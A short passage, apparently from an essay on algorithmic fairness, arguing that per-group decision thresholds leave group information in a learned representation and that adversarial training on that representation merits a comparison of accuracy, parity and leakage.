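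Thresholds also leave the encoder unchanged, so Z contains as much information about S as before, and anyone who attaches a new head starts with no protection. An organisation with twenty tasks has to set and maintain twenty sets of thresholds, and it can't require a vendor to use any of them.

An adversary on Z might therefore be worth adding even if it never improves accuracy at a given parity gap, because a joint objective could match group thresholds and an output penalty on accuracy and parity while leaking less group information from Z. Testing this would require comparing accuracy, parity and leakage across methods, including group thresholds, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
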